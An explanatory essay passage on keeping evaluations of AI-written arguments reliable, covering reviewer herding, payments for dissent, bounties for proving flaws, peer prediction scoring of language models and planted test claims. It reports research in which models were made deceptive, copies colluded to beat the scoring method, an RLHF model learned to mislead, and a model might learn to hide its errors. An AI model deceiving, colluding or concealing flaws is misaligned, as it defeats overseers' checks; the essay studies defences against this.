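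The developer can avoid this by asking each engineer for the strength of their own evidence as well as their overall belief. An engineer whose test is right 70% of the time would report that it multiplied or divided the odds by 2.3. Anyone can then combine the reports by multiplying. But the engineers need to know how reliable their tests are, and few people do without practice on cases with known answers.

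### Paying for dissent

Once Ann and Ben have each examined and approved the change, Carol has nothing to gain from examining it herself. The developer could give her a reason to look by paying her extra for rejecting it.

Let being right be worth 1 to Carol, and suppose that an examination is right 70% of the time. The size of the extra payment then determines how much effort she will put in:

| Extra payment for rejecting | Highest cost at which Carol examines the code | What she does if it costs more |
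|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Approves without looking |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | Approves without looking |
| 0.69 | 0.10 | Either verdict, without looking |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | Rejects without looking |
| 1 | 0 | Rejects without looking |

A small payment for rejecting an argument doesn't motivate a later evaluator to examine it, and a large one leads her to reject it without evidence. Ivanik and Lukyanov (2025) prove the general rule in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* that information is worth most to someone who would otherwise be indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

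In their model, evaluators earn more for giving the less popular verdict. If everyone stops examining the evidence and repeats the same verdict, that verdict becomes more popular and the payment for disagreeing grows, until examining the evidence may be worthwhile again. This works best if popularity is measured over the whole record of verdicts. If it depends heavily on the latest verdicts, evaluators can alternate between yes and no forever without anyone examining the evidence.

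Such payments also cannot make the expected number of examinations unlimited. Evaluators examine an argument only when the examination is worth at least its cost, and every such examination shifts the shared belief. But the belief can lose only the uncertainty it started with. If each examination has a fixed cost F and the starting odds are even, Ivanik and Lukyanov's bound on the expected number of examinations is 0.25/F². With a cost of 0.1, an endless chain of evaluators contains at most 25 real examinations on average.

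A better scheme pays for dissent only if a later evaluator confirms it. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) finds that a planner who cares about later evaluators should reward people whom the next person imitates. Suppose Carol gets extra money for rejecting the change only if Dan examines it and rejects it too. If the extra payment is set at the best level, she is willing to spend up to 0.14 on an examination instead of 0.10. Dan is more likely to confirm a real problem than an invented one, so Carol does better by looking for a real one.

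The same rule would bring back the original problem if it were applied to approvals, because in a settled chain each person imitates the one before. Smith and colleagues also find that evaluators should lean against the popular verdict, which makes their own evidence more visible, but that some herding is still optimal. Smith and Sørensen (2005) explain in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* that herds can form even among unselfish people, because evaluators have only a few verdicts to choose from and these cannot convey everything they know. These theoretical results assume that people calculate their rewards exactly, but real evaluators might respond to a payment for dissent just by complaining more.

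### A bounty for overturning old verdicts

A developer could reward a new opponent, such as a fresh AI model, for overturning old approvals, instead of paying ordinary reviewers to disagree. If the opponent only has to persuade a judge, it may learn to quibble, as critics did in debate training. The developer can avoid this by rewarding the opponent only when it proves a flaw, for example by successfully logging in with an empty password.

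*Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) analyses such a bounty. Its example is firms deciding whether to replace a machine that may be faulty, but it fits the password change. Each engineer's own examination is right 75% of the time. An engineer can then pay 0.7 to run a test that proves half of all flaws and never raises a false alarm. Proving a flaw earns a bounty of 2, and everyone sees the test's result. Undecided engineers reject the change.

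| | No test available | Test and bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes that someone proves to be flawed | 0% | 85.9% |
| Flawed changes that engineers end up accepting | 7.7% | 14.2% |
| Sound changes that engineers end up rejecting | 30.8% | 0% |

If sound and flawed changes are equally common, the test lowers the overall error rate from 19% to 7%. But engineers accept nearly twice as many flawed changes, which is the most important error for a durability reward to prevent. Without the test, one engineer who finds a problem rejects the change and everyone else follows. When the test is available, that engineer runs it instead, but it misses half of all flaws. If it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw drops from 75% to 60%, and two favourable examinations in a row are then enough for everyone to accept the change.

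A larger bounty doesn't always help. In another of their examples, engineers accept 14.3% of flawed changes with no test available, 11.1% with a bounty of 0.25, and 12.5% with a bounty of 0.5.

The bounty also has to grow as confidence in a claim grows. If a test costs 0.2 and finds half of all flaws, then by Cheredina and Lukyanov's formula, an engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw will run it only for a bounty above 3. At a 1% chance, the bounty has to exceed 39. A developer who wants someone to challenge old, trusted verdicts must therefore offer the largest bounties for the claims that look safest. Bounties may also not work for claims such as "this summary is fair", because there may be no proof to reward.

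### Peer prediction for language models

Another approach keeps the idea of comparing evaluators but changes what counts as a good match. Peer prediction pays people according to how well their answers help to predict other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to evaluate and train language models without an answer key. Their method works as follows:

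1. Several models answer the same question separately.
2. Another model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one of these answers is. Qiu and colleagues call it the expert, although it needs no expertise in the subject.
3. The expert reads a second model's answer and estimates the probability of the first answer again.
4. The second model's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.

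The procedure repeats for every pair of models. An answer that raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.92, and one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 scores −0.69. An answer that repeats what the expert already expected scores almost nothing, since raising the estimate from 0.90 to 0.92 adds only 0.02. A reward based on the share of evaluators who agree would give such an answer full credit.

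Honest answers help the expert because they reflect the same truth. A model that solves a hard problem can also show the expert where weaker models are likely to go wrong, but a weak model's answer gives the expert little information about what a stronger one would write.

If all the models start from a common prior, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium yields a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that even without a common prior, honesty remains approximately the best strategy, as long as there are enough models and experts and their priors come from the same population.

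#### Training and evaluation

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by training it on 50,000 false or misleading answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training. Training on an ordinary judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

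In the experiment, training with peer prediction repaired a model that the researchers had deliberately made deceptive. The same training seemed to make little difference to normal models, so the experiment doesn't show that peer prediction can make them more truthful.

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to tell honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times. They compare the expert to a juror. A witness makes little difference to a strong juror who can work out the answer alone, but a weak juror has to rely on the witness, which makes the gap between honest and dishonest testimony easier to see. The pattern also appeared with Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension model, which had learned to mislead through RLHF rather than being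 instructed to deceive.

Detecting deception is easier than detecting error. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with whether answers were correct, the correlation was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters but −0.16 for one with 7 billion, which tended to give wrong answers higher scores. For an ordinary judge, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low, but the change of sign means a developer can't simply pick the strongest expert available.

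The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 for mathematics to 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. One run of the method over 37,000 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models took 20 to 80 hours of processor time, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary judge rating one model.

#### Collusion

The theorems cover only a single model that considers lying while the others are honest, not models that lie together. Qiu and colleagues tested group deception with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert. One deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, deception scored better than honesty. A much weaker expert resisted group deception better, although its results were mixed when three copies were deceptive. The researchers call protection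 against collusion an open problem.

Models may cause the same problem without coordinating. If all the other models overlook the empty-password case, a model that spots the flaw may score worse than one that misses it, because its answer is less useful for predicting theirs. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, are likely to share such errors. If the models can read one another's answers, an answer can also predict the others by influencing them, so peer prediction needs blind evaluation too.

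### Planted claims

All of these remedies depend on how often evaluators catch false claims. A developer cannot determine this from the verdicts alone, but can measure it by planting claims with known answers among the real ones. Qiu and colleagues similarly recommend choosing an expert by testing several candidates on a small set of questions with known answers.

A few planted false claims are enough to reveal an evaluator who has stopped checking. An engineer who catches 40% of flaws would approve ten flawed changes in a row only 0.6% of the time, while one who confirms old approvals without reading the code would approve all ten every time. Estimating how often false claims survive requires more planted claims. If 20 out of 100 planted flaws survive every check, the true survival rate for flaws of that kind is probably between 13% and 29%. If none survive, the rate could still be as high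 as 3%.

The planted set also needs sound changes. Otherwise, an evaluator who rejects everything gets a perfect score, and the developer doesn't find out how much good work the process rejects.

Realistic flaws are hard to plant. A flaw that a person inserts by hand may be much easier to find than one that survived because a model learned which tests engineers run. A developer can make the planted flaws more realistic by using the AI system's own mistakes on tasks with answer keys, along with the arguments it wrote for them, and by replacing these with newer ones as training continues. But subjects with answer keys may differ from those where the developer has no other way to check. The flawed code must also stay out of the live system.

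### Measuring survival

A laboratory could use planted claims to test the durability reward directly. It would collect several thousand claims whose truth it knows, half true and half false, and have the AI system write the best argument it can for each. First evaluators would judge them all, and the claims they accept would go to later evaluators after a week, a month and six months. The laboratory would assign each accepted claim at random to one of four conditions:

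| | Earlier verdicts hidden | Earlier verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Argument hidden | Claim only | Claim and verdicts |
| Argument shown | Claim and argument | Everything |

Studies should report the shares of true and false claims that survive in each condition at each date. Dividing the true-claim share by the false-claim share gives the likelihood ratio. Suppose 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones survive when evaluators see only the claim, and 95% and 80% survive when they see everything. Survival would then raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 75% in the first condition but only to 54% in the second, even though the second produces much more agreement.

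Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% in the survival rate of false claims takes about 350 accepted false claims per condition. Including an equal number of true claims brings the total to 2,800 claims and 8,400 later verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict, these would take 1,400 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Code audits would take far longer, so a laboratory might use AI evaluators for most of them and people for a sample. The laboratory would also have to tell any human evaluators afterwards which claims were false.

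The dates would show whether waiting is worthwhile. If evaluators keep turning against false claims between the first month and the sixth while their agreement with true ones holds steady, the delay is providing evidence. If agreement doesn't change for either kind of claim, the developer could give the reward after a month without losing any evidence.

The laboratory should repeat the measurement at several points while it trains a model on the durability reward, using new claims each time. If false claims survive more often at each successive point but true ones do not, the model is learning from the reward to make its errors harder to find.
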